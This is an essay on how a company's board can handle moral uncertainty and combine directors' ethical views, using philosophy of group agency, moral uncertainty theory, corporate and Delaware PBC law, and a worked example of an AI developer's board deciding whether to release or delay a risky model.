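# Whose Moral Uncertainty Guides a Company, and How a Board Can Combine Its Members' Ethical Views

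## The problem: one company, several moral views

A company signs contracts, sells products and answers in court as one party, but the people who direct it may hold quite different moral views. Often this does little harm, because directors (the people shareholders elect to oversee a company and make its largest decisions) can agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Sometimes, though, it matters a great deal. A board may have to decide whether to sell a product that would help millions of people but has a small chance of causing a disaster. It must choose even if one director thinks no benefit could justify the risk, another thinks the benefits plainly do, and a third cannot tell who is right.

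The company then faces two questions. The first is whose moral uncertainty should guide the choice: the board's, that of the executives who run the company day to day, or the company's own, if a company can have any. The second is how a board can combine several ethical views into one coherent decision.

### Companies as agents

Philosophers call an organised group a group agent when it forms and acts on its own beliefs and goals through a decision structure. *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) gives firms, courts with several judges, non-governmental organisations and states as examples. An agent in the ordinary sense has beliefs about its surroundings and goals for how they should be, and it acts to bring its surroundings closer to those goals. A company settles what it takes to be true and what it is trying to do through board votes, budgets, delegated powers and minutes, and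 its staff act on the result.

Many groups act together without being agents in this sense. Workers on strike cooperate for a common effect, and two friends carrying a sofa coordinate their intentions, but List attributes the agency in such cases mainly to the individuals. A company, however, can outlast everyone in it. His example is the oil company Exxon, which, according to a *Guardian* report, predicted climate change accurately in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades publicly disparaging such science. Many of its managers and employees have since left, but few people think this clears the company of responsibility.

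A sceptic will answer that "the company believes" is shorthand for the complicated ways individuals think and act. List replies that the individual-level explanation is often too complicated to give and may not be available at all. Economists, for example, explain firms' behaviour by treating them as agents that maximise expected profit, and there is no neat way to translate such explanations into statements about particular employees. This seems a better argument that the idea of company beliefs is useful than that companies have minds. The theory of corporate attitudes that List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit is meant to support the stronger claim. A board can rely on the weaker one, because the company must decide whether to sell the product and somebody must be able to explain why.

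### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot find out which is which. Her uncertainty is factual, since she has no doubt that killing the patient would be far worse than leaving him with a rash. She should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would do more good.

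Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral principles are correct, and it can remain even when all the facts are known. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Alice, who has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. In their other example, which is closer to a boardroom, the members of a government know that a carbon tax would make people now alive worse off and would, on balance, benefit people in the future, but they do not know how to weigh one group against the other.

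Moral doubt and factual doubt can be hard to tell apart. Sophie, another of the book's characters, thinks it is wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but she is unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person. MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be bizarre if whether she should eat chicken depended on which kind of doubt she has, and conclude that people should handle moral doubt the same way as factual doubt.

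Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject this. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever she believes about them. Weatherson adds that someone who acts on her beliefs about rightness as such cares about rightness instead of the things that actually matter. The usual reply is that nobody has easy access to the true principles and people must act anyway. This reply is stronger for a board, because five directors who disagree about which moral theory is true cannot usefully resolve to follow the true one.

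### One unsure person, or several who disagree

Disagreement among directors is different from uncertainty within one director's mind, and a board can have either without the other. Five directors may each feel certain and still hold different views. They may also all waver between the same two principles, to the same degree, and have nothing to argue about.

Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, point out that philosophers have built separate theories for the two situations. Moral uncertainty theory is about what an individual should do given her own moral doubts. According to public reason liberalism, a school of political philosophy, when reasonable people disagree about morality, a government may enforce only laws it can justify to all of them. When Barrett and Schmidt apply moral uncertainty theory to governments, they find that it requires somebody's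 degrees of confidence in different moral views, and it is unclear whose to use. The same problem arises for a company.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). A judgment, by contrast, is a yes-or-no verdict. List and Pettit (2002) call it "an on or off affair" in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. A person can judge a claim about probability, such as "the chance of rain is above one half", but the probability is then part of the claim, and the verdict is still yes or no.

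Boards deal mostly in judgments, because a motion either passes or fails. This loses information about how confident each director is. If one director has a credence of 0.55 in a claim and another has 0.99, both may vote yes, and the minutes will show two identical votes.

Judgments also differ from preferences. Friends choosing a restaurant need only rank the restaurants. A promotions committee has to judge whether a candidate is qualified, has enough experience and will work well with colleagues, and its decision on the promotion has to be consistent with those judgments. List and Pettit include corporations that must comply with policies endorsed by their shareholders among such groups. These groups want their judgments to reflect their members' views and to be consistent with one another.

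### Absolute limits and balancing

An absolutist holds that nobody may cross a certain limit, whatever the benefits. A surgeon is an absolutist about killing if she would refuse to kill a healthy patient for organs, whether they would save five people or five thousand. Philosophers also call such a rule lexical, after the way a dictionary orders words. Just as the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same, benefits matter only among options that respect the limit.

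Someone who holds a balancing view weighs risks against benefits and lets either outweigh the other. For example, a town council might keep a fast road open because it gets ambulances and commuters across town. The council accepts that there will be a few accidents, but would close the road if they became frequent enough.

Absolutists have difficulty dealing with probabilities because almost everything carries some risk. Driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian, so a rule against any chance of killing would forbid the trip. A natural solution, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to permit an act only if its probability of killing an innocent person is below a threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. But nothing seems to favour 0.1 per cent over 0.2 or 0.01. Speed limits are similarly arbitrary, and governments still enforce them, but a speed limit isn't meant to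 mark the exact point at which driving becomes wrong.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example of balancing in a real company. Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and that not building it would deprive humanity of such benefits, but that building it too fast is reckless. He says the company spent years seeking a middle way. By September 2026 he had concluded that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. New evidence changed how he weighed the benefits against the risk, whereas an absolutist reading the same evidence would have asked only whether the risk had passed the limit.

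### Averaging over moral theories

What should one person do who gives some credence to each of several moral theories? The best-known answer borrows from the standard theory of choice under factual uncertainty, which tells people to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. Here the weights are credences in moral theories, and the things weighed are scores for choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons that a theory gives for choosing an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an option *A* is

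EC(*A*) = P(T₁) × c₁(*A*) + P(T₂) × c₂(*A*) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(*A*)

where P(T₁) is the person's credence in the first theory, c₁(*A*) is the score which that theory gives to *A*, and so on through all *n* theories. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) considers a lottery winner who wants to give away much of the money and hesitates between an effective malaria charity and close relatives. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, under which the charity scores 1,000 and the family 10. The winner's other 0.6 is in a theory of special duties to relatives, under which the charity scores 40 and the family 60.

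- Charity: 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424
- Family: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40

So the charity gets the money, even though the winner thinks the theory favouring the family is more likely to be true. Supporters of the formula see this sensitivity to stakes as a strength. Makins compares it to wearing a seatbelt, which makes sense because a crash would be very bad, even though most drivers do not expect one.

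However, the result depends heavily on the scores, and it is not obvious where they come from. A moral theory may settle how large one difference in value is relative to another within the same theory, but it does not fix how its units compare with a rival theory's. If both of the impartial theory's scores are divided by 100, it still ranks the options in the same order and proportions, but the charity's total becomes 28 and the family's about 36, so the recommendation flips. (Any divisor above 33 is enough.) The formula is also open to what philosophers call swamping, in which a theory that the person thinks almost certainly false determines the result because its scores are enormous. And some moral views supply no scores at all, such as the Ten Commandments, which, as Makins remarks, do not put a number on keeping the Sabbath.

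### A board with a model to release

AI developers now face choices where this matters. On 24 November 2026 Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported fears among staff at two of the leading developers. More than two dozen sources saw a dangerous and growing gap between AI's power and human control over it. Six days after that report, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

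Suppose an AI company has finished a new model. Its board of five directors, A to E, can either release the model now or delay it for six months. The company's safety bar limits the risk of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. The directors have to judge three claims.

- **P:** Releasing the model now carries a risk of catastrophe above the safety bar.
- **Q:** The company may not impose a risk above the bar, whatever the benefits.
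- **R:** The bar obliges the company to delay.

All five accept that R is true exactly when P and Q are both true. They also agree that if R is false, release is the better option.

| Director | View | P | Q | R | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Absolutist; thinks the risk is above the bar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delay |
| B | Balancing; thinks the benefits outweigh the risk | Yes | No | No | Release |
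| C | Absolutist; thinks the risk is below the bar | No | Yes | No | Release |
| D | Balancing; thinks the benefits outweigh the risk | Yes | No | No | Release |
| E | Absolutist; thinks the risk is below the bar | No | Yes | No | Release |

P is a factual claim, even though it is about a probability, and Q is a moral one. A and B interpret the safety evidence in the same way but disagree about morality. A and C share a moral rule but disagree about the evidence, so a better test of the model might resolve their disagreement, though not the one between A and B. B and C disagree about both P and Q, yet both want to release the model. None of the five has made a logical error, since every row of the table is consistent with the agreed link between the claims.

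The table records the members' judgments but not how confident they are in them. B rejects Q but might give it a credence of 0.3, and C might have only narrowly rejected P. The table also has no row for the chief executive, who may have her own moral doubts and will have to carry out whatever the board decides.

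## Deciding whose moral uncertainty counts

Barrett and Schmidt distinguish three things that a government's moral uncertainty could mean. The first is the doubts of a particular person who wonders what the government should do. The second is the credences of a rational person, whether or not anyone actually has them. Barrett and Schmidt think a rational person could divide her confidence among the main moral theories in many ways, though high confidence in a deeply racist view would be irrational. The third is the credences of a collective, such as the government or the whole society. Somebody would have to construct these from individuals' beliefs, and Barrett and Schmidt leave open how to combine the beliefs and whether to include everyone's, those of all reasonable people, or only those of the parties to the decision.

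A company could have moral uncertainty in any of these senses, but some of the reasoning about governments does not carry over. Public reason liberals demand so much justification for laws because governments force people to obey them. Nobody expects a bakery to justify its menu to every reasonable citizen, because anyone who dislikes it can shop elsewhere. A company also has owners, who put in money and expect some say in what happens to it. But a company whose product could cause a catastrophe is not much like the bakery, because the victims might include people who have never bought anything from it. They can no more opt out of the risk than a citizen can opt out of a law she rejects.

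### The directors and the executives

The case for counting the directors' moral uncertainty is the most straightforward. They make the decision, have seen the safety evidence, and will have to answer for the result. There are also only five of them in the worked example, so each can say how confident she is in Q, the claim that no benefit justifies a risk above the safety bar.

However, five people are a poor sample of moral opinion. If C and E retired and two firm believers in balancing replaced them, the board's confidence in Q would drop even though nobody had learned anything new about morality. A defender can reply that directors need not rely on their first reactions. A director who finds out that many thoughtful people disagree with her has a reason to become less sure, so outside opinion can influence the decision through the directors' own credences, but only if they look for it.

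The chief executive may know far more about the model than any outside director, and may have spent months thinking about the moral question. The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known reason for discounting her doubts in a 1970 article. As *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) recounts, he regarded an executive as an employee of the company's owners, whose job is to run the business as they wish. On this view, her moral doubts may guide what she does with her own money, and perhaps whether she resigns, but not what the company does.

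Hart and Zingales also consider the more practical worry that people with discretion to act on ethical concerns can pass off self-interest as ethics, because such concerns are hard to quantify. This worry applies to boards too. For example, an executive whose bonus depends on this year's launch may favor the balancing view because of that bonus.

Executives can also change their moral positions without any input from the owners. Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026), in *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, compare two letters by Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock. In 2020 he wrote that BlackRock would be increasingly willing to vote against directors whose companies made too little progress on sustainability disclosures. In 2023 he wrote that it was not BlackRock's place to tell companies what to do. BlackRock manages its investors' money, and it is hard to see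 how both letters could have expressed those investors' views.

A company could still reasonably use an executive's judgment when there is no time to call a meeting, for example if a released model starts behaving dangerously at night. The board should also hear her moral views along with her account of the evidence, but the directors would still decide how much to believe her.

### The company as an agent

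The philosopher Peter French argued from the late 1970s that a corporation can itself be a moral agent because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and levels of authority and rules that determine when a decision by the people in those positions counts as the corporation's own. A sales manager who tells a customer over drinks that the company would never sell a dangerous product is only giving his opinion, but the same statement becomes company policy if the board adopts it by the proper procedure. An obvious objection is that real decisions often bypass the chart. A founder may settle everything over dinner and have the board approve it the next day, in which case the company's official doubts have little effect on what it does.

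List and Pettit add that a group's view on a claim need not follow from its members' views on that claim. Suppose a charity will fund a clinic only if the clinic is necessary, affordable and safe. Each of its three trustees thinks the clinic fails a different one of these requirements and meets the other two. If the trustees vote on each requirement and use the results to decide whether to fund the clinic, every requirement passes by two votes to one. The charity is then committed to the view that the clinic meets all three, which every trustee rejects. To work out the charity's view, an outsider would need to know what the trustees think about all the connected claims and which procedure they use.

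The charity's view still depends entirely on what the trustees think and do. According to its reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, List and Pettit's 2011 book *Group Agency* is philosophically interesting mainly because it holds that group agents are real and not reducible to individual ones, while also holding that all social explanation must essentially be about individuals.

So a company can be uncertain even when no director is. If A, C and E are certain that Q is true, and B and D are certain that it is false, the company has no settled view. If it gives each director equal weight, its credence in Q is 0.6. It may also behave like an unsure person, by taking outside advice or avoiding steps it cannot reverse.

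Conversely, a company may have adopted an absolute limit ten years ago and trained its staff to apply it to every product, while each of its current directors has a credence of only 0.5 that the limit is right.

Hedden gives a stranger case in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*. An urn contains black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls in equal numbers, and somebody draws one object. One person learns only that it is black, and another learns only that it is a cube. Each has a credence of 0.5 that it is a black cube, but if the group's evidence includes whatever any member knows, the group should be certain. If both had instead learned only that the object was black, each would again have a credence of 0.5, and the group should too. The members' credences are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot determine what the group should believe.

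### Does the company really have a view of its own?

Reductionists think that a group's attitudes are just the result of applying a rule to its members' attitudes. List and Pettit disagree. They rely on a theorem which says, roughly, that no rule short of dictatorship will always combine members' consistent attitudes into consistent group attitudes. They also assume that group agents are rational, and conclude that group attitudes cannot always come from a rule. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, uses the same mathematics to argue for reductionism.

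Flanagan rejects the assumption instead. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing anything about her brain. But a company can answer only through a spokesperson, who can only report what some procedure has produced. To find out what the company intends, we have to know how its members voted and which rule turned their votes into a decision. Group intentions must therefore come from rules, so the theorem implies that some of these intentions are not fully rational.

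Flanagan's example is a 1949 United States Supreme Court case in which a dissenting judge complained that "conflicting minorities in combination" had produced the result. People treat such a ruling as the court's decision even when the majority's views on the reasons contradict it. He concludes that group agency meets only a minimal standard of rationality, one that rules out, for example, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

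This argument is convincing for a single vote, since nobody can know what the court decided without knowing how it counts votes. It seems weaker for attitudes that show up in years of conduct, such as how much risk a company will tolerate. Flanagan accepts that behaviour can reveal some attitudes, but thinks it cannot reveal a decision as specific as offering a particular contract.

Sugden (2012) also questions the rationality requirement in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?*, a critical notice of the same book. If a company can get by with inconsistent judgments, as many people do, the theorem is less of a problem for it. Spiegel (2026) continues the dispute in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asking whether groups really exist and contrasting List and Pettit's theory with an evolutionary account of how individuals coordinate their intentions.

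A board does not have to wait for the answer, because even if Flanagan is right that groups are often inconsistent, the directors can choose a procedure that keeps their own decisions consistent. But they would have to give up the hope that the company has a conscience they could consult when their own views don't settle a question.

Another question is whether a company is capable of moral doubt. A thermostat, for example, is not uncertain about the ethics of heating, because it cannot consider the question. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, sets a fairly undemanding standard for companies. A group is morally competent if it can grasp moral reasons, relate them to its evidence and control its goals and actions accordingly, even if it has no feelings and sometimes makes mistakes.

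These abilities depend on people at every level. A junior engineer may be the first to notice that a product is hurting someone, and the company can respond only if her concern can reach the people who decide. A company can therefore lose its moral competence by reorganising. Suppose the board changed its rules so that it could discuss P, whether the risk is above the bar, but never Q. Every director might still worry about Q, but the company could not consider it. List and Pettit think that few groups would adopt such a rule and that the law should forbid it. De Haan replies that a company may find the rule profitable and that not every society will have such a law.

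A company with working channels for raising moral concerns can be morally uncertain in a useful sense. But its existing policies will often not cover a new kind of product, and the directors would then have to form the company's view before they could defer to it.

### The shareholders

If executives work for the owners, it may be the owners' moral views that count. Friedman thought owners would generally want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Hart and Zingales answer that shareholders are ordinary people who also care about things besides money. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 worth of pollution would presumably want her company to do the same.

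Friedman's followers can reply that companies should make money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. That works for charitable gifts, but a company can often prevent a harm far more cheaply than anyone can repair it. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling the kind of high-capacity magazines used in mass shootings. A shareholder who worries about shootings may do less good by donating her dividend to gun control than Walmart would by not selling the magazines. Catastrophic risk from AI is a more extreme example, since shareholders could not use their dividends to undo the catastrophe.

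In their model a company chooses between a clean and a dirty action, and a shareholder votes for the clean one if

π(clean) > π(dirty) − λ × *d*

Here π is the profit from each action, *d* is the damage the dirty action does to other people, and λ is the weight, from 0 to 1, she gives to the good of society. If the clean action earns $80 million and the dirty one earns $100 million but does $50 million of damage, she votes for the clean one when her λ is above 0.4. Hart and Zingales assume that people feel responsible only for what they help decide, so the same shareholder would still pay full price for shares in a dirty company. The share price therefore does not reflect her moral views, and a board that wants to know them must ask her.

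But λ measures how much a shareholder cares about the damage relative to money, not her credence that causing it is wrong. A shareholder with a λ of 0.2 might be quite certain that pollution is wrong and still care more about money. The formula also cannot represent an absolutist, because even someone with a λ of 1 will vote for the dirty action once the extra profit exceeds the damage. A board can learn what its owners want from shareholder welfare, but their moral uncertainty is only part of that.

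It is also difficult to find out what shareholders want. Zingales notes in *Corporate Democracy* (2024) that managers who aim only at profit hardly need to consult shareholders, whereas those who aim at shareholder welfare must get shareholders to report their preferences truthfully and then combine them. Only 11 per cent of retail investors vote their shares, according to *The Investor as Citizen in a Changing Capitalist Order*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) attributes this to a collective action problem, since one person's stake is usually too small to justify reading long documents about every vote. It suggests having AI systems represent shareholders.

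Three index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 29 per cent of the votes at a typical large American company. Hart and colleagues would rather have a randomly chosen assembly of a fund's investors decide or recommend how the fund votes on environmental, social and political issues. The assembly would have roughly 100 to 150 people, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's account. Hart and colleagues credit earlier researchers with pioneering the idea at a Dutch pension fund. They concede that members may lack expertise, that interested parties may try to capture the assembly, and that those who agree to serve may not be typical investors, but they argue that the alternatives suffer more from these problems.

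An assembly could hardly decide whether to release a particular model next week, and the company might not want to show its confidential test results to 150 strangers. The assembly could more easily discuss Q in advance, because the choice between an absolute limit and a balance of risks and benefits does not depend on any one model.

### The people put at risk

Shareholders can sell their shares, and profits compensate them for some of the risk. Many of the people a catastrophe would harm have neither advantage. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Motorists endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also benefit from cars, ambulances and deliveries. This justification would be harder to give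 to someone who faces a risk from an AI model and gains nothing from the model.

One suggestion is to use the attitudes to risk of the people affected. The encyclopedia describes a government that can either add six months to the average life by reducing air pollution or add three months by preventing fatal road accidents. Cautious people might prefer the second option because it protects them against a rare disaster. Lara Buchak argues that a decision-maker should evaluate the effects on each person according to that person's attitude to risk. Luc Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be for herself. If either is right, directors who enjoy taking risks with their own savings should not apply the same attitude when deciding for strangers.

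However, an attitude to risk is different from a moral view, because someone may hate taking risks without believing that companies have a duty to avoid them. The public also disagrees about morality at least as much as the board does, and giving every reasonable person a veto would block almost everything. Delay affects people too, such as a patient who might have benefited from a drug the model helped to discover.

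Barrett and Schmidt argue that a reasonable person's objection to a law is some evidence that the law is wrong, and that this evidence matters most if she thinks the law disastrous rather than second best. They therefore favour a strong presumption against laws that some reasonable people reject, which a government may override when the moral stakes are high. A board could likewise treat serious public objections as reasons to be less sure of its plan, without letting any one objector decide.

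### The credences that the evidence supports

The candidates so far are all people or groups, and any of them may be overconfident. Suppose every director is certain, after reading one article, that benefits can justify any risk. If only the directors' actual credences matter, this board has no moral uncertainty. That seems absurd, and it is the main reason to look to the credences that the evidence supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same distinction with the doctor Jill. If she became convinced without evidence that drug B was the cure, prescribing it would make sense relative to her beliefs but not relative to her evidence.

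Hedden argues that what a group should believe depends on the group's evidence, not on its members' beliefs. He assumes that evidence consists only of truths and that a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in each claim. If both assumptions hold, a group that follows its evidence will automatically be consistent. Many philosophers reject the second assumption, and it is especially hard to accept for morality, where it is far from clear that the arguments for and against Q support a credence of exactly 0.43 in Q.

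It can also be unclear what evidence a group has. If one director has read a worrying safety report and the other four have not, the company has that evidence on the view that a group has all the evidence any member has, but not on the view that it has only the evidence all members share. Hedden leans towards a third view, on which the answer depends partly on how the group is organised. A board can make the question less pressing by circulating the report.

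The main complaint about Hedden's theory is that nobody could use it, because no one can look up the ideal credences. He replies that what a group should believe is a separate question from which procedure will bring it closest to that. Voting might be a good procedure even though votes do not determine what the group should believe. This seems right, and it means that the evidence is the standard the directors should try to meet, rather than a competitor to them. A jury similarly tries to find out what happened without being able to observe it.

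### What if moral uncertainty does not matter?

Weatherson, Harman and Hedden deny that moral beliefs affect what anyone ought to do, so they would consider it a mistake to look for whose moral uncertainty counts. Harman argues that if moral beliefs had this effect, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and she thinks it is not. Hedden argues that any rule for acting on moral doubt has to compare how much is at stake under rival theories, and that such comparisons are impossible. This is consistent with his view of groups, which is about what they should believe. Weatherson adds that a person who is unsure about morality may also be unsure how to deal with that doubt, then unsure how to deal with the new doubt, and so on without end. Philip Trammell has shown that, under moderately strong assumptions, the recommendations converge as one goes up the levels of doubt, so the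 regress need not rule out acting on moral uncertainty.

Abelard Podgorski has a reply to all three, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia, about people whose moral and factual beliefs are connected. Suppose a donor relies on one adviser, who tells her that theory 1 is true and that a flood is coming. She is sure that he is either right about both or wrong about both, and she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. If he is wrong, theory 2 is true and there will be no flood. In either case, charity Y is slightly better than charity X. But theory 1 rates X very highly if there is no flood. If theory 1 is in fact true and we combine it with her even odds on a flood, we will tell her to choose X, even though she knows that X is the worse choice.

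If the three philosophers are nevertheless right, B's credence of 0.3 in Q has no bearing on what B ought to do, and the board should not average over moral theories. But most of the board's problem remains. The directors still disagree about P, and all three philosophers accept that factual uncertainty matters. The directors also still disagree about Q, and somebody has to decide. The board would then have to choose whose moral judgment to trust, which makes competence more important and representativeness less important.

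### Tests for choosing among the candidates

Legitimacy is the justified right to exercise power. Hart and colleagues borrow three sources of it from political theory: who decides, how they decide, and how good the results are. They also separate legitimacy towards investors from legitimacy towards the public. A board can use these as tests, but it needs to adapt them.

Results are little help in judging a board's decisions when the danger is a rare catastrophe. A board that released a model with ten times the permitted risk would still avoid catastrophe 99 times in 100, and would then look prudent if judged by its record. A board therefore has to rely mostly on who decides and how.

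Letting shareholders decide would satisfy investors but not the public, while letting a panel of the public decide might satisfy the public but not investors. The five directors do not represent either group very well. Their advantage is that they can examine confidential evidence, question the chief executive, argue with one another and give reasons. A board should also ask whether it can find out a candidate's credences before it has to act, whether the candidate can understand both the evidence and the moral arguments, and whether the candidate stands to gain from one answer. A personal stake counts against an executive with a launch bonus and against directors who own a lot of stock.

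For the release decision, the directors' own credences are the best ones to use, provided that the directors treat them as estimates of what the evidence supports and are willing to revise them. They can ask the chief executive for her moral views as well as her facts, and put Q to a panel of investors and members of the public before any model is ready. They should settle all this before they know which candidate favours release. Otherwise they may favour whichever group agrees with them, so that B and D might defer to shareholders and A to the public.

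## Checking what the company's charter and the law already settle

Before the five directors compare their moral views, they should find out which ones they may act on. A company's charter is the founding document that sets out its purpose and classes of stock. In Delaware, it is called the certificate of incorporation. Most large American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated there, so Delaware law governs what duties their directors owe and to whom.

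Delaware law supports treating the directors as the people whose moral uncertainty counts. Section 141(a) of the Delaware General Corporation Law puts the board in charge of the company unless the law or the charter provides otherwise. Directors may take advice from the chief executive, outside experts or a panel of investors, but they must make the decision themselves. A citizens' assembly could therefore advise the board on Q, the claim that no benefit justifies a risk above the safety bar, but it could not decide for the board whether to accept Q.

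### What directors of an ordinary company owe

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care mostly requires them to inform themselves before they act. In 1985 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent when they approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the interests of the company and its stockholders ahead of their own. Directors also breach it if they knowingly have the company break the law, even when that would be profitable.

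The duty of loyalty also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's most serious risks. In 2019 the same court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because he alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. By the same reasoning, director D may not refuse to hear about a model's risk, though D may decide that the model's benefits outweigh it.

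Within these limits, the business judgment rule gives directors a lot of freedom. Courts presume that directors with no personal stake in a decision acted on adequate information, in good faith, and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless a stockholder rebuts this presumption, a court will not consider whether the decision was wise. For example, Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, refused to install floodlights at its stadium even though other teams drew bigger crowds at night. A stockholder sued, alleging that Wrigley cared more about baseball as a daytime sport, and about the neighbourhood, than about profit. An Illinois court dismissed the suit in 1968, partly because a declining neighbourhood might hurt the team in the long run.

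Directors have less protection if they say openly that they are putting something else ahead of the stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's directors had justified as a way to preserve the classified-advertising site's culture of community service. Directors have even less room to put other goals first when the company is being sold. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. In Gadinis's view, Musk's offer was so far above what the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties. On that view, they could not have turned him down for being the wrong person to run a public forum.

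Director A, the absolutist who thinks the risk is above the bar, could therefore vote for delay at an ordinary company, but she would be wise to choose her reasons carefully. A court would almost certainly leave her alone if she argued that a catastrophe would ruin the company. She would sound more like the directors of Craigslist if she argued that releasing the model would be wrong however rich it made the stockholders. So the law encourages her to give the first argument, even though it is not her own reason for delay. It is an argument that a balancing director would use, and it would stop supporting delay if the expected profit were high enough.

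Anthropic made a related point in 2023, when it introduced the trust that now elects much of its board. It wrote that people debate whether directors may serve anyone besides stockholders, but that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue them, so directors have every incentive to put stockholders' financial interests first.

### The duty to balance

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public that it will pursue. Under section 365 of the General Corporation Law, its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives the company's benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term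 good.

The duty to balance does not seem to rule out directors who are absolutists about catastrophic risk, meaning that they refuse to let anything outweigh it. Section 365 does not assign weights to the three interests or require directors to weigh them afresh each time. A board could adopt the safety bar after considering all three, and let profits influence its decisions only when the risk is below the bar. That seems a reasonable way to strike a balance. A director who refused to consider what a delay would cost the stockholders would be harder to defend.

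Courts are unlikely to examine the balance closely. Directors satisfy section 365 if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A and D could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both meet this standard. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public cannot, even if the company affects them. The stockholders who sue must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of that and shares worth $2 million.

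The form therefore lets conscientious directors act on their views but puts little pressure on the others. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that PBC status gives its board "legal latitude" without making directors accountable to the public. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Alphabet, an ordinary corporation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reaches the harsher conclusion that all three ultimately resolve tensions in favour of financial interest. Eleven days after its publication, Anthropic paused the general release of its new advanced models. That is some evidence against such a sweeping conclusion, though a pause can also protect a company's reputation and hence its profits.

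### A rule about which reasons count

OpenAI has agreed to something stricter than balancing. It began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and in October 2025 it reorganised its commercial business as a PBC controlled by that nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan first. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". A public official therefore bargained for the people a catastrophe would harm, which would not have happened if OpenAI had been an ordinary PBC from the start.

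The central commitment both attorneys general obtained is that, on safety and security issues, directors of the PBC must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places this rule in the PBC's charter, using the exception in section 141(a) that lets a charter limit the board's powers. On other matters, such as office leases and advertising, the directors balance competing interests as they would at any PBC.

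OpenAI's rule is stricter than an ordinary lexical priority, which would put the mission first but let stockholders' returns break a tie. Suppose a six-month delay and an immediate release would serve the mission equally well, but the release would earn an extra $2 billion. Under OpenAI's rule, directors may not choose the release because of the $2 billion.

But the rule does not answer Q. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. An absolutist could argue that taking an unacceptable risk of destroying humanity does not benefit all of it. A balancing director could argue that humanity includes the patients who would go without new treatments if AI were delayed. Both arguments rest on the mission, not on stockholders' interests. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the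 first year under the agreement, criticises OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the reorganisation. Restoring them would strengthen the case for caution, but a company can promise to build AI safely without deciding whether any particular risk is too high whatever the benefits.

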